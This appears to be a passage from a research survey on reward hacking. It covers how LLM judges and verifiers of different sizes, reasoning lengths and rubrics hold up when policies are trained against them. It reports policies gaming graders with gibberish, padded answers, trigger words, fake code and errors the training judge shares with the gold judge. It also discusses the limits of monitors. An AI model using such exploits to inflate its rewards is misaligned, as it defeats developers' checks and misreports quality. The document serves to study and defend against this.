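Random variation between runs probably doesn't explain the difference. Wang's 95% interval for the delay between the 1.5B and 3B judges runs from no delay to a factor of 1.6, while a power law with α = 0.9 would give a factor of about 2.3. A logarithmic curve through the two smaller judges puts the 7B judge's onset at 33 steps. Wang found 49, but the data are noisy enough that the logarithmic curve could still be right.

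The choice of threshold accounts for part of the jump. Under the 7B Qwen judge, h levels off at 0.37, so it is rising slowly when it crosses 0.3, and a slightly better judge would have delayed the crossing much longer. At a threshold of 0.5, the estimated onsets are 19, 26 and 192 steps. The last is mostly extrapolated because three of the four runs never reached the threshold. By that measure, 2.5 times the budget allows more than seven times the pressure. At a threshold of 0.6, onset might never occur, and the 7B judge would look safe at any pressure even though it accepted almost half of all wrong answers.

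In the other families, the number of calls allowed grew much more slowly with judge size. A Llama judge 2.5 times as large as another allowed only 1.23 times as many calls, and an OLMo judge five times as large as another allowed 1.33 times as many. The judges in these comparisons also come from different releases, so size may not be the only difference.

These onsets mark when the judge starts accepting many more wrong answers, which can happen before true quality starts to fall. In 33 of Wang's 42 runs, the accuracy of the training answers was still rising at the 0.3 onset. Part of that rise came from the policy concentrating on answers to which it already assigned the highest probability.

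Held-out accuracy gives a comparison closer to the definition of b\*. After 150 steps, or 9,600 judge calls, the 0.5B policy's accuracy had fallen from 33% to 9% with the 1.5B Qwen judge and to 25% with the 3B judge, but was still 33% with the 7B judge. The minimum size a Qwen judge needed to prevent a decline over that much training was therefore somewhere between 3 and 7 billion parameters. With a 7B OLMo judge, accuracy still fell to 21%.

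### Accurate judges with easy exploits

Wang's correlation between accuracy and depth comes from ordinary instruction-following models that weren't trained as judges. It doesn't always hold for models that were. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, fine-tuned a small model to verify mathematical answers. It became more accurate on a fixed test set, but a policy trained against it learned to submit a single symbol or a stretch of gibberish, which the verifier accepted. The less accurate original model wasn't exploited this way in their runs. Larger judges in their tests were generally harder to fool with such tricks, though not immune.

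Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer an explanation. For each kind of junk answer, they multiply how often the policy produces it before training by how often the judge accepts it. The product is the rate at which training would initially reward that exploit, and it predicted which exploit would take over first much better than the judge's average accuracy did. Average accuracy hardly reflects an exploit that makes up one answer in a thousand, but if the judge nearly always accepts it, training can make it common. (The researchers had to plant the exploits in the policy's earlier training, because a small policy almost never produced them by itself.)

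The type of error can greatly change when hacking begins, even if the judge's size stays fixed. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against a frozen 27-billion-parameter judge and added a bonus for one known flaw at a time. On an instruction-following dataset, hacking began at step 116 when the bonus was for particular words, at step 301 for a particular format, and at step 478 for self-praise. Across both datasets, hacking began between steps 68 and 478 in six of the eight settings and never appeared in the other two. It began sooner when the rewarded flaw already tended to occur in good answers, probably because training reinforced the flaw along with the quality.

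The exchange rate also depends on the training method. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* trained policies on grade-school mathematics with a penalty on large gradients.

This 2026 work got the same result from a weaker judge with that penalty as from a stronger judge without it. Without the penalty, the policy learned to get high scores from a 1.5-billion-parameter judge by adding extra brackets and made-up HTML tags. An exchange rate measured under one training recipe may therefore not hold under another.

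### Better grading of an incomplete rubric

For open-ended answers, developers often give the judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for one prompt, such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X." The score is the weighted share of criteria the judge marks as met. A policy can exploit a judge's mistakes in applying the rubric or omissions in the rubric itself. Scale AI's *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measures these two problems separately.

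The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, using one of two judges. The weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, agreed with the panel on 92% in both fields. The researchers counted a credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it. Under the weaker judge, the share of new credits that were wrong grew to 65% in medicine, as described earlier, and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

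Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, followed the same pattern. The policy trained against the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained against the stronger judge improved until step 350 and then kept nearly all of its gain. Because the stronger judge never clearly failed during the run, the result gives only a lower bound on how much more optimization it can withstand than the weaker judge.

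Parameter count again predicted accuracy poorly. Among the judges the researchers considered, Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly credited 37% of all medical criteria, while the smaller gpt-oss-20b wrongly credited 5%.

GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as gpt-oss-120b, but the mix of errors was nearly the same. In a third of these errors, the answer met only one of a criterion's two requirements. The researchers interpret the similar mix as a sign of a basic limitation in rubric grading. But the sevenfold difference suggests that a better judge can avoid most of these errors, and more careful checking would probably catch a missed requirement.

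Checking answers more carefully against a rubric can't fix flaws in the rubric itself. After medical training under the stronger judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained policy to the original on 86% of prompts when it graded by the rubric, but preferred the original on 78% of prompts when it compared the answers without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

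This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. Over training, the answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and made more false claims. A judge that applied such a rubric perfectly would still reward most of the additions, so more judge compute can't fix this kind of failure unless the judge may also look beyond the rubric.

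The reversal may be somewhat smaller than it looks. For the rubric-free comparison, the researchers prompted the models to mark down long answers with several errors, which partly built in a different idea of quality. They also ran each configuration only once, and they present the link between the rubrics' weights and the decline as a correlation. The stronger judge still helped: in ratings without the rubric, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points under the weaker judge and 0.95 under the stronger one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

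### Limits of frozen-judge experiments

Every run in these experiments keeps the same judge budget throughout. A developer could instead start with a small judge and switch to a larger one when hacking begins, but the benefit depends on whether answers that fool the first judge also fool the second. Wang took wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges and scored them with the 3B Llama judge. Answers that had fooled the 1.5B Qwen judge hardly fooled the Llama judge more than ordinary wrong answers did, while those that had fooled the 3B and 7B Qwen judges fooled it somewhat more. A late switch might therefore undo much of the early damage, but Wang didn't continue training after a switch, and the policy could then find the new judge's errors.

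Retraining the judge is another possibility that a frozen design excludes. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate its value. If a developer divides a run of total distance d into k equal stages and trains a new judge on fresh labels before each one, the final gold score rises by

β·d·ln k

Ten stages would add about 2.3·β·d, and a hundred would add twice that, so fresh labels would replace a larger judge. The formula assumes that α and β stay constant across stages and that the distances are additive. The researchers didn't test it with actual retraining.

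Small policies may also behave differently from large ones. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that can. Wang's policies were about as small. Neither experiment can rule out the possibility that policies above some level of ability exploit judges much faster, which would make the gap account plausible again.

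Finally, a larger judge differs from a smaller one in more than the compute it uses per answer. It also has different weights, more knowledge and usually more training compute. When the 7B Qwen judge holds up longer under optimization than the 3B one, the cause may be more thorough checking of each solution or greater mathematical knowledge. Separating these explanations requires varying the amount of reasoning per answer while keeping the judge's weights fixed.

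## Experiments that vary how much a judge reasons

A judge that reasons before scoring an answer can use more or less compute without changing size. Liu and colleagues trained policies against judges that wrote, on average, about 43, 200 or 982 tokens of reasoning per answer. They fine-tuned each judge separately from the same 8-billion-parameter model, so the judges' weights differ, but much less than those of a small model and a large one.

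### Judges trained to imitate a gold judge

The gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on those scores. The non-reasoning judges learned to output a score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning along with its score, and were then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the gold judge's. The researchers then froze the judges and used GRPO to train three policies against them for up to 1,200 steps, based on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. During training, the gold judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

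By the end of training, the policies had hacked every non-reasoning judge. Most reached the top score of 9 from the judge they trained against while their gold score fell. With larger judges, the gold score peaked higher and fell later, much as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. In runs with the 14B judge and the Llama policy, none of the four KL penalty strengths tested prevented hacking.

Gold scores kept rising for policies trained against the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Gold scores for policies trained against the 1.7B reasoning judge eventually fell, though less sharply than with the non-reasoning judge of the same size.

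The table compares judges by their agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Judge | What it learned from | Agreement | Gold score of its policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | Gold scores | 87.8 | Fell by the end |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | Gold scores, plus rubrics the gold judge wrote | 89.7 | Fell by the end |
| 4B, reasoning | Gold scores and long reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
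| 8B, about 982 tokens | Gold scores and long reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 8B, about 200 tokens | Gold scores and medium reasoning | 86.0 | Lower on average than with 982 tokens |
| 8B, about 43 tokens | Gold scores and short reasoning | 79.9 | Worst hacking of the three lengths |
| 4B, reasoning | Gold scores only | 85.1 | Fell by the end |
| 8B, reasoning | Gold scores only | 86.0 | Fell by the end |

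Judges that reasoned longer agreed more with the gold judge, and their policies hacked less. But agreement alone is a poor predictor of hacking. Three of the judges had agreement scores of about 86, yet their policies' gold scores variously rose, fell or ended up in between. The 14B judge with rubrics had the highest agreement and still did not prevent hacking.

Reasoning before scoring was also not enough to prevent hacking. The judges in the last two rows reasoned, but they were trained only on the gold judge's scores, not its reasoning, and policies hacked them as they had hacked the non-reasoning judges. Policies trained against an off-the-shelf Qwen3-4B reasoning judge also got rapidly rising scores from it, while their gold scores improved little.

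Longer reasoning increases a judge's compute by much less than it increases the number of tokens the judge writes. If a judge reads 1,000 tokens of prompt and answer, writing 982 tokens instead of 43 multiplies its output by 23 but its operations by only 1.9. A 4B judge that reasons at the same length needs a little over half the operations of the 14B non-reasoning judge. However, writing a token takes longer than reading one, and Liu and colleagues gave the reasoning judges as many GPU machines as the policy's training. Going by the gold scores, a developer would gain far more by using a judge's compute for longer reasoning than for a larger model.

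But some policies in this study learned to deceive the gold judge, including the one with the best gold scores.

### Errors that a judge shares with the gold judge

Given that discovery, a rising gold score anywhere in the table is not enough to show that a judge withstood optimization. This policy's gold score rose because the gold judge had the same weakness as the judge it was checking. Measured by true quality, the 4B reasoning judge failed as well, which the researchers discovered by reading the answers.

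Suppose the training judge's score is the sum of true quality, an error it shares with the gold judge, and an error of its own. The gold judge's score is then true quality plus the shared error. The difference between the two scores reveals only the training judge's own error. If true quality falls by 2 points while the shared error grows by 5, the gold score rises by 3 and looks like progress.

This could explain much of the table. A judge that learns from the gold judge's reasoning becomes a closer copy of it. It makes fewer errors of its own, so the errors it shares with the gold judge become the easiest to exploit. Judges that learned from scores alone, or from very short reasoning, probably kept more errors of their own. Policies would have found those first, and the gold judge could recognize them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of imperfect verifiers, similarly describes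 the reasoning judges as moving the hacking to the gold judge. The slow early rise in gold scores may still have been real improvement, and the rise probably sped up when the policies found the exploit. The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit of longer reasoning was real improvement and how much came from exploiting the gold judge.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) defends the use of gold judges by arguing that a fixed bias shifts a score curve by a constant, so it can't create or hide a divergence between two curves. This is correct for a fixed bias, but the argument doesn't cover a shared error that grows as the policy's answers change, because such an error lifts both curves together.

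In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer grade-school mathematics problems and judge its own answers, then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted. The answer format left little room for reasoning, which kept accuracy near 20%. Training raised the model's acceptance rate from 72% to 94%, but its accuracy against the answer key did not change. Gemma-3-12B, a model from another developer that took no part in the training, accepted 76% of the wrong answers before training and 92% after. Zhou's figures imply that Gemma's overall acceptance rate rose from about 81% to 93%, so a researcher who had used Gemma as the gold judge would have reported a clear improvement.

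Using a gold judge from a different model family therefore only partly solves the problem. A falling gold score is fairly good evidence of hacking, but a judge may not be robust even if the gold score rises.

### Reasoning judges that were more accurate and trained worse policies

In creative writing, reasoning seemed to make judges worse as a source of reward. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict, without reasoning, which of two Reddit stories had received more votes. This model, their gold judge, agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used its verdicts on about 22,000 further pairs to train judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The answer-only judges learned to copy the verdicts directly, and the reasoning judges learned through GRPO, with a reward for matching them.

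The policies have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and are trained by online direct preference optimization (DPO). At each step, the policy writes two stories for each of 192 prompts, the judge picks the better story in each pair, and the update makes that story more likely relative to the other. The judge reads each pair in both orders, and the training program drops the pair if the two verdicts cancel out.

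The reasoning judges were more accurate than the answer-only judges at every size on fixed pairs of human-written stories. But when the gold judge compared the policies trained with each type, those trained with answer-only judges reached a higher peak Elo in seven of eight matched settings, with an average advantage of 126 points across all eight. The exception was the smallest policy trained with a 4B judge. Five of the eight gaps stayed clearly above zero when the researchers resampled the comparisons, but each setting had only one run per type of judge.

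Policies also lost more after their peak under reasoning judges, an average of 130 Elo compared with 60. The clearest case had a 4B policy and a 4B reasoning judge. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from that judge rose from 1,808 to 1,971, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501.

When policies were trained against two checkpoints of the same 4B reasoning judge, the more accurate checkpoint produced the worse policy. The judge agreed with the gold judge on 79.2% of pairs after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300.

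In mathematics, Lyu and colleagues retested the two verifiers that Huang and colleagues had compared. With the same starting policies, the more accurate verifier was again easier to exploit. Policies exploited it in all three runs, but exploited the other verifier in only one.

Test-set accuracy leaves out answers optimized to fool the judge and counts all errors equally. Raychev and colleagues point out that two judges with equal error rates can push a policy in different directions, because the effect of a wrong verdict depends on which pair it concerns. Even nearly correct scores are useless to GRPO if they are all tied within a group, so *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures ties separately from accuracy.

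### Judge size and policy size

The same experiments varied the sizes of the judge and the policy. With a 4B policy, an 8B answer-only judge trained a better policy than a 4B judge did, and a 14B judge did better still, so enlarging the judge kept helping well beyond the size of the policy. Raychev and colleagues fitted a line to all 16 combinations of judge and policy. For answer-only judges, each doubling of the judge's size was associated with 136 more Elo, and each doubling of the policy's size with 176. (A lead of 136 Elo means that the gold judge would prefer that policy's story about 69% of the time.) For reasoning judges, the figures were 116 and 119, and the gains were less regular, with the 8B judge training a slightly better policy than the 14B judge.

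These are gains in gold-rated quality over a run of roughly 460 steps, so they can't be converted into an exchange rate for b\*. The 4B policy peaked at steps 420, 460 and 430 with the 4B, 8B and 14B answer-only judges, respectively. These peaks came too late in the run to clearly mark the onset of hacking. The fit also uses six coefficients for 16 points, so it describes these runs but is a poor basis for predicting others.

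Policy size had a large effect on when the gold rating peaked under the 4B reasoning judge. The 8B policy peaked near step 130 and the 4B policy near step 320, while the 1.7B and 0.6B policies were close to their peaks when the run ended. The gap account predicts this pattern. The result conflicts with that of Gao and colleagues, whose two policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and fits poorly with Wang's crossed comparisons of policies and judges.

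But the size gap can't be the whole explanation, because the 8B policy didn't peak until step 450 under the 4B answer-only judge, where the gap was the same. Something about the reasoning judge made it easier for a large policy to exploit. Steps are also a crude measure of optimization pressure, since a larger policy may change more with each update.

### How far the two studies agree

The studies tested different kinds of reasoning judge. Raychev and colleagues used judges that learned only from final verdicts, like those in the last two rows of the earlier table. Liu and colleagues found that policies hacked such judges too. Their successful judges learned from the gold judge's reasoning. The story experiments couldn't use this method because their gold judge doesn't produce any reasoning.

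Across the two studies, judges trained on the gold judge's reasoning won when it reasoned, and answer-only judges usually won when it answered directly. Judges that work the same way as the gold judge may share its errors, which could produce this pattern even if reasoning made no difference to true quality. Raychev and colleagues suggest that a fine-tuned judge may fall back on the preferences of the model it started from when it judges unfamiliar stories. If so, the answer-only judges and the gold judge might agree for reasons unrelated to what readers like.

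The researchers used a second judge, a much larger Qwen3 model, to compare stories from policies trained against each type of judge. It preferred the story from the policy trained against the answer-only judge in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is close to even. The second judge was also an answer-only model from the same family, so even a decisive result would have been weak evidence about human readers.

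The stories give some reason to doubt the gold ratings. With a 4B policy and a 4B judge, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only snapshot opened with the same line. A judge that sees one prompt at a time cannot detect this repetition, however long it reasons.

The two studies still conflict on judges that don't reason. Policies hacked all of these judges in the first study, but in the second, gold ratings mostly stayed high until the end with answer-only judges. A difference in optimization pressure may explain this. The story policies had written about 177,000 stories after 460 steps, while a 1,200-step run with the batch size that Liu and colleagues used involves at least 1.2 million answers. In a separate set of runs with an answer-only judge, Raychev and colleagues also found that loosening the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point raised the peak gold rating from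 about 380 to about 1,120. If those runs had already been past the point where optimization does harm, a looser penalty should have made the results worse. Training in the second study may have been too short for the answer-only judges to fail.

### Solving the problem before judging the answer

How a judge reasons can matter more than how long it reasons. Zhou took wrong answers from the trained policy and gave them to the same 4B judge with different instructions. The judge accepted 71.9% of them when told to recompute the solution and reject the answer if uncertain, but 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before making any comparison. It could see the policy's answer in both cases.

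The judge could solve 93% of these problems, so it could have caught the errors. Seeing a plausible answer first evidently biased its own calculation toward that answer. Such judging errors come from careless checking, and changing the procedure can remove most of them.

In a stricter version, the judge solves the problem without seeing the policy's answer and accepts only an exact match. Zhou used this as the training reward in three runs, and the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The reward prevented hacking, but the policy's accuracy hardly changed, and the runs lasted only two rounds.

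For this kind of judge, Zhou proves a bound that doesn't mention optimization pressure at all. A wrong answer can pass only if the judge independently makes the same mistake, so

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's accuracy on problems the policy gets wrong

A policy could still learn the typical mistakes of a judge with 93% accuracy, but it would gain only on the 7% of questions that the judge gets wrong. This limit rises as the policy improves, because the problems the policy still gets wrong will tend to be hard for the judge too. A stronger policy may therefore need a stronger judge, even though training the same policy for longer does not.

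The method may also use less compute than it seems to, because the judge's solution doesn't depend on the policy's answer. A developer can compute the solution once per question and compare every answer in the GRPO group with it. Judging compute then grows with the number of different questions and hardly at all with the number of answers.

The method has two severe limits, though. First, the judge must be able to solve the task. In a best-of-16 test on programming problems, Zhou measured how far the judge's acceptance rate for the selected programs exceeded the share that passed hidden tests. Having the judge solve each problem first reduced this excess from 38 to 23 percentage points for an 8B judge but raised it from 59 to 64 for a 1.7B judge, whose own programs were mostly wrong. Second, the task needs a final answer that a program can match, which rules out stories and advice.

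### More votes

None of these studies trained policies against the same judge with different numbers of votes. Raychev and colleagues tested voting only on fixed data, where the majority vote of 5 or 16 verdicts from a reasoning judge was modestly more accurate than a single verdict. They considered the gain too small to justify the extra compute, so they used a single verdict per ordering in training.

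*OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for judges of computer-use agents, found that rerunning the same judge on the same input changed 6–9% of its verdicts, which suggests how much randomness voting could remove. Training already averages over such noise because the policy receives scores for thousands of similar answers, so an extra vote has roughly the same effect as an extra sample.

On the same benchmark, longer thinking improved the weakest judge by a few points and the best judges by almost nothing. Pooling different judges' votes didn't help either. At least one judge was right in 99% of cases, but voting couldn't identify which one.

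Shared errors also limit what a panel of judges can do in training, as *Judging the Judges* (2026) notes of its own ensembles for rubric-based training. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), the trained policy picked up the judges' systematic errors, and using a jury preserved the errors that its judges shared. For instance, if several judges hesitate over the same type of question, the policy learns to refuse it.

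In Zhou's experiment, a policy trained against a panel of three judges from different families and was rewarded only when all three accepted its answer. The share of its wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% before training to 73% after. For a larger judge that had no part in the reward, the share rose from 56% to 85%. Three judges use about three times the compute of one, and here training against them led the policy to make errors that fool judges in general.

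### What would isolate the effect of reasoning

Each of these training comparisons changed something besides reasoning length. Liu and colleagues trained their three 8B judges on different reasoning traces, and the judge with the shortest traces had 125,000 training examples instead of about 165,000. Raychev and colleagues changed the judge's training method along with its format. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, only the stronger judge reasoned, but the two judges were also different models.

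A clean test would use a single judge with one set of weights and cap its reasoning at different lengths, such as 0, 250, 1,000 and 4,000 tokens. The judge's prompt, the policy's starting weights, the training questions, the algorithm and the number of scored answers would stay the same, with several runs at each cap. The questions would need an answer key that neither model sees, so that true accuracy could be measured without a gold judge. Each run would continue until true accuracy fell. A run that ended before then would give only a lower bound on when the decline starts. Repeating the test with policies of several sizes, as Wang did for judges without reasoning, would show whether stronger policies need judges that reason longer. Further runs could use the same compute for extra votes instead.

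Capping a judge's reasoning can exaggerate the benefit of long reasoning, because a judge that has learned to reason for 1,000 tokens may do worse when cut off at 250 than a judge trained to reason briefly. Training the judge on a mixture of lengths before the experiment, and then freezing it, would reduce the problem.

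## Experiments with verifiers whose errors are known, and the value of audits

In the experiments so far, researchers mostly discovered a judge's errors after a policy had exploited them. They can also start with a verifier that is always right, add known types of error to a copy, and train a policy against that copy while the original scores the same answers. This requires no gold judge, and researchers can trace any harm to a type of error they chose.

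### Random errors and extra samples

The simplest way to add known errors to a verifier is to flip its verdicts at random. Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), training Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics. They graded answers against an answer key, then reversed a share x of the verdicts on wrong answers and a share y of those on right answers. To see whether extra training compute makes up for a worse verifier, they tried rates from 0 to 50%, with 8, 16 or 32 answers per question.

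In principle it should. A wrong answer now earns a reward with probability x and a right one with probability 1 − y, so the average benefit of being right shrinks from 1 to

J = 1 − x − y

While J is positive, training still pushes in the right direction, but more weakly. Averaging over N answers reduces the noise by a factor of √N, so matching a clean verifier should take roughly 1/J² times as many answers. That is about 6 times as many when both error rates are 30%, and 25 times as many when both are 40%. At 50% the verdicts contain no information, so no number of answers is enough.

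For the 1.5B policy, the fitted results come very close to

accuracy = 0.51 + 0.57·s − s² + 0.034·log₂ r

where s = x + y and r is the number of answers per question. Doubling r adds 3.4 percentage points. Flipping 40% of both kinds of verdict costs about 18 points, which would take more than five doublings to recover. Mitsuhashi and colleagues conclude that compute cannot close the gap, but this seems too strong. In their own additional runs, the 1.5B policy did better with 64 answers per question and 30% flips than with 4 answers and no flips. Four answers make a weak baseline, but the result is about what the 1/J² estimate suggests.

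The KL penalty in these runs may explain part of the remaining gap. Noise shrinks the useful part of the reward but leaves the penalty unchanged, so at J = 0.4 the penalty is in effect 2.5 times as strong relative to the useful reward, and longer training doesn't change that ratio. *Checking the Checkers* also finds that random errors can lower final accuracy when training includes such a penalty.

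The fitted formula is unreliable in its details. Each setting was run only once, and the formula implausibly implies that a verifier whose two error rates add up to 0.3 trains a policy about 8 points better than a perfect verifier does. The researchers also report that rejecting right answers does more harm than accepting wrong ones, although the formula treats the two errors almost alike. *Checking the Checkers* surveys experiments on code in which accepting wrong answers did more harm at equal J. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found little difference and does not conclude that either error is generally preferable.

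If a judge's errors are random, the 1/J² estimate also shows when taking more votes per answer saves compute. A majority of nine votes cuts a 30% error rate to about 10%, which raises J from 0.4 to 0.8 and reduces the number of answers needed by a factor of four. This saves compute only if one vote takes less than about 0.6 times the operations of generating an answer and training on it. The judge in the earlier example that wrote 4,096 tokens of reasoning exceeds that limit, so generating more answers would take less compute than collecting nine votes on each.

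### Damage to what the verifier checks

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* changes what the verifier checks. The policy must explain why an access gate allowed or blocked an action by an AI agent. The gate applies fixed rules to ten features, such as the user's role and the target domain. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations of values, so a program can work out exactly which features a decision depends on. An explanation's true score is the harmonic mean of its precision (the share of cited features that are relevant to the decision) and its recall (the share of relevant features that it cites).

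Suppose three features settle a decision. An explanation scores 1 if it cites exactly those three. An explanation that also cites five irrelevant features has a precision of 3/8 and scores 0.55. A "sufficiency" verifier checks only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision, so it gives both explanations full marks.

Before training, the researchers tested each damaged verifier on pairs of explanations of known quality. The selection error is the chance that the verifier scores the worse explanation higher, with a tie counting as half an error. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter policy, whose true score started at 0.73, against each verifier for 150 steps.

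| Verifier | Selection error | True score after training (one or two runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Checks only the allow/block decision | 0.504 | 0.71 |
| Sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Recall without precision | 0.132 | 0.69 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.043 | 0.82 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.308 | 0.64 |
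| Cannot tell some related features apart | 0.030 | 0.84, 0.81 |

Under the sufficiency verifier, the policy learned to pad its answers. In one run the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5, and on unfamiliar gates the verifier's score reached 0.94 while the true score fell to 0.67. Under the verifier that checked only the decision, nearly every answer got full marks, so the policy learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

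Selection error and the direction of the verifier's bias predicted the harm. Let s be the selection error and u the share of steps in which the scores within a group differed, so that the policy could learn from them. The loss in true score, compared with training on the exact verifier, was roughly

loss = β·s·u

with β about 1.8 for verifiers that overrate explanations on average and about 0.8 for those that underrate them. For the first sufficiency run, s = 0.21 and u = 0.55 give a loss of 0.21, and the actual loss was 0.20. The recall-only verifier and the one with 15% noise had similar selection errors and did similar damage, but the recall-only verifier did it with only half as many effective steps.

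Overrating explanations did no harm if the judge still ranked them correctly. One language-model judge initially gave the policy's explanations an average of 0.88 when their true average was 0.73. But its selection error on cases from the training distribution was only 0.09, and the policy trained against it ended at 0.87, level with the exact verifier's average. Group-based training subtracts the average score, so adding the same amount to every score has no effect.

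Selection error is one minus a pairwise accuracy much like Wang's AUC. It worked here, though accuracy predicted poorly for some trained judges, probably because the test pairs deliberately included padded explanations and other degenerate ones, and so covered exploits a policy might reach. The researchers fitted the formula after the first set of runs, and its coefficients did not carry over to a second implementation, where the sufficiency verifier's damage was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with 0.22 originally. Again, verifiers that overrate did more harm per unit of selection error, but the size of the difference was very uncertain.

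### Systematic errors that training finds, and some it doesn't

Both 15% noise and the sufficiency verifier left the policy worse than it started. Longer training should at least partly average out the noise because the policy produces more answers, but under the sufficiency verifier those extra answers should reinforce padding.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic verifier errors in the same setup. They trained policies to add decimal numbers, with about 128,000 answers per run, and gave the verifier one fault at a time. Randomly flipping its verdicts mostly just slowed learning, and so did consistently rejecting one kind of correct answer. For example, when the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, a Qwen policy learned to answer in Chinese.

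Consistently accepting wrong answers did lasting harm. Accuracy reached about 86% with an exact verifier, but it stalled at 64% when the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when the word was "python". With "Certainly", the policy added the word to the start of ordinary solutions, after which every answer earned full reward and learning stopped. With "python", it wrote imitation Python code followed by an invented result. Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by how good the answers containing each word were before training, since rewarding a habit found in good answers stalls progress, while rewarding one found in bad answers reverses it.

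The overall error rate did not predict these outcomes well. One verifier accepted answers within a certain distance of the true sum on either side, and another accepted only those on one side. The one-sided verifier made strictly fewer errors, yet policies trained with it were worse, probably because it consistently pushed them to err in one direction. Giving a judge more compute could therefore, in principle, make the resulting policy worse if it removes only some of the judge's errors.

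But training doesn't exploit every systematic error. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied the flaws that already exist in MBPP, a widely used set of small programming tasks. Each task has about three tests, and some wrong programs pass them every time. Zhang trained one 1.5-billion-parameter policy with these tests as the reward and an identical policy with about 105 generated tests per task.

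The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points. But on held-out tasks, the policy trained with about 34 times as many tests per program was only 0.2 points better than the one trained with the original tests, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points. The share of rewarded programs that were wrong didn't grow over 400 steps, and the starting model already made the same kinds of mistakes. Each flaw in the tests affected only one task, so there was probably no general trick to learn. A larger policy, or one trained for longer, might still find one.

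### When reward rises and correctness falls

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* also gives an exact condition for true quality to fall during training, for a fixed verifier that rejects no right answers. Let p now stand for acceptance, the share of all answers that the verifier accepts, and let q again be the share of accepted answers that are wrong, or the hacked share. Correctness is then p·(1 − q). Writing ṗ and q̇ for the rates at which p and q change, correctness falls while reward rises exactly when

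p·q̇ > (1 − q)·ṗ

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted answers shift toward errors, and the right side is the correctness gained as the verifier accepts more answers overall.

Suppose p is 0.70 and q is 0.50, so 35% of all answers are right. If p rises by 0.02 per step and q by 0.01, the gain from p is 0.010 and the loss from q is 0.007, so correctness improves even though the hacked share is growing. If q instead rises by 0.03 per step, the loss is 0.021 and correctness falls, even though the reward curve is the same as in the first case.

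Whether q grows at all depends on the two terms of the condition given earlier, which the researchers call hack bias and leakage. Hack bias is the self-reinforcement of errors that are already common. Leakage is a side effect of learning to prefer right answers to rejected ones, and it can either promote hacking or hold it back.

A simulation separated the two forces by varying only the rejected answers. Every run began with p at two thirds, q at 0.3 and a hack bias of 1.2. With an initial leakage of +1, correctness rose briefly and then fell. With −1 it began to fall later, and with −3 it kept rising throughout the plotted range. Correctness can therefore rise in one run and fall in another with the same verifier and initial error rate, depending on the answers the verifier rejects.

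### Why the training record cannot reveal the errors

The work proves that a monitor with access to every question, answer, verdict and weight update in a run cannot determine from this record alone whether the verifier accepted any errors.

The proof compares a case where some accepted answers are wrong with one where every accepted answer is right. The training program uses the verdicts but never checks whether the answers are correct, so with the same random seed both cases produce identical records. A monitor must then raise the alarm in both cases or in neither, so it is wrong in one of them. A monitor that makes random choices raises the alarm equally often in both.

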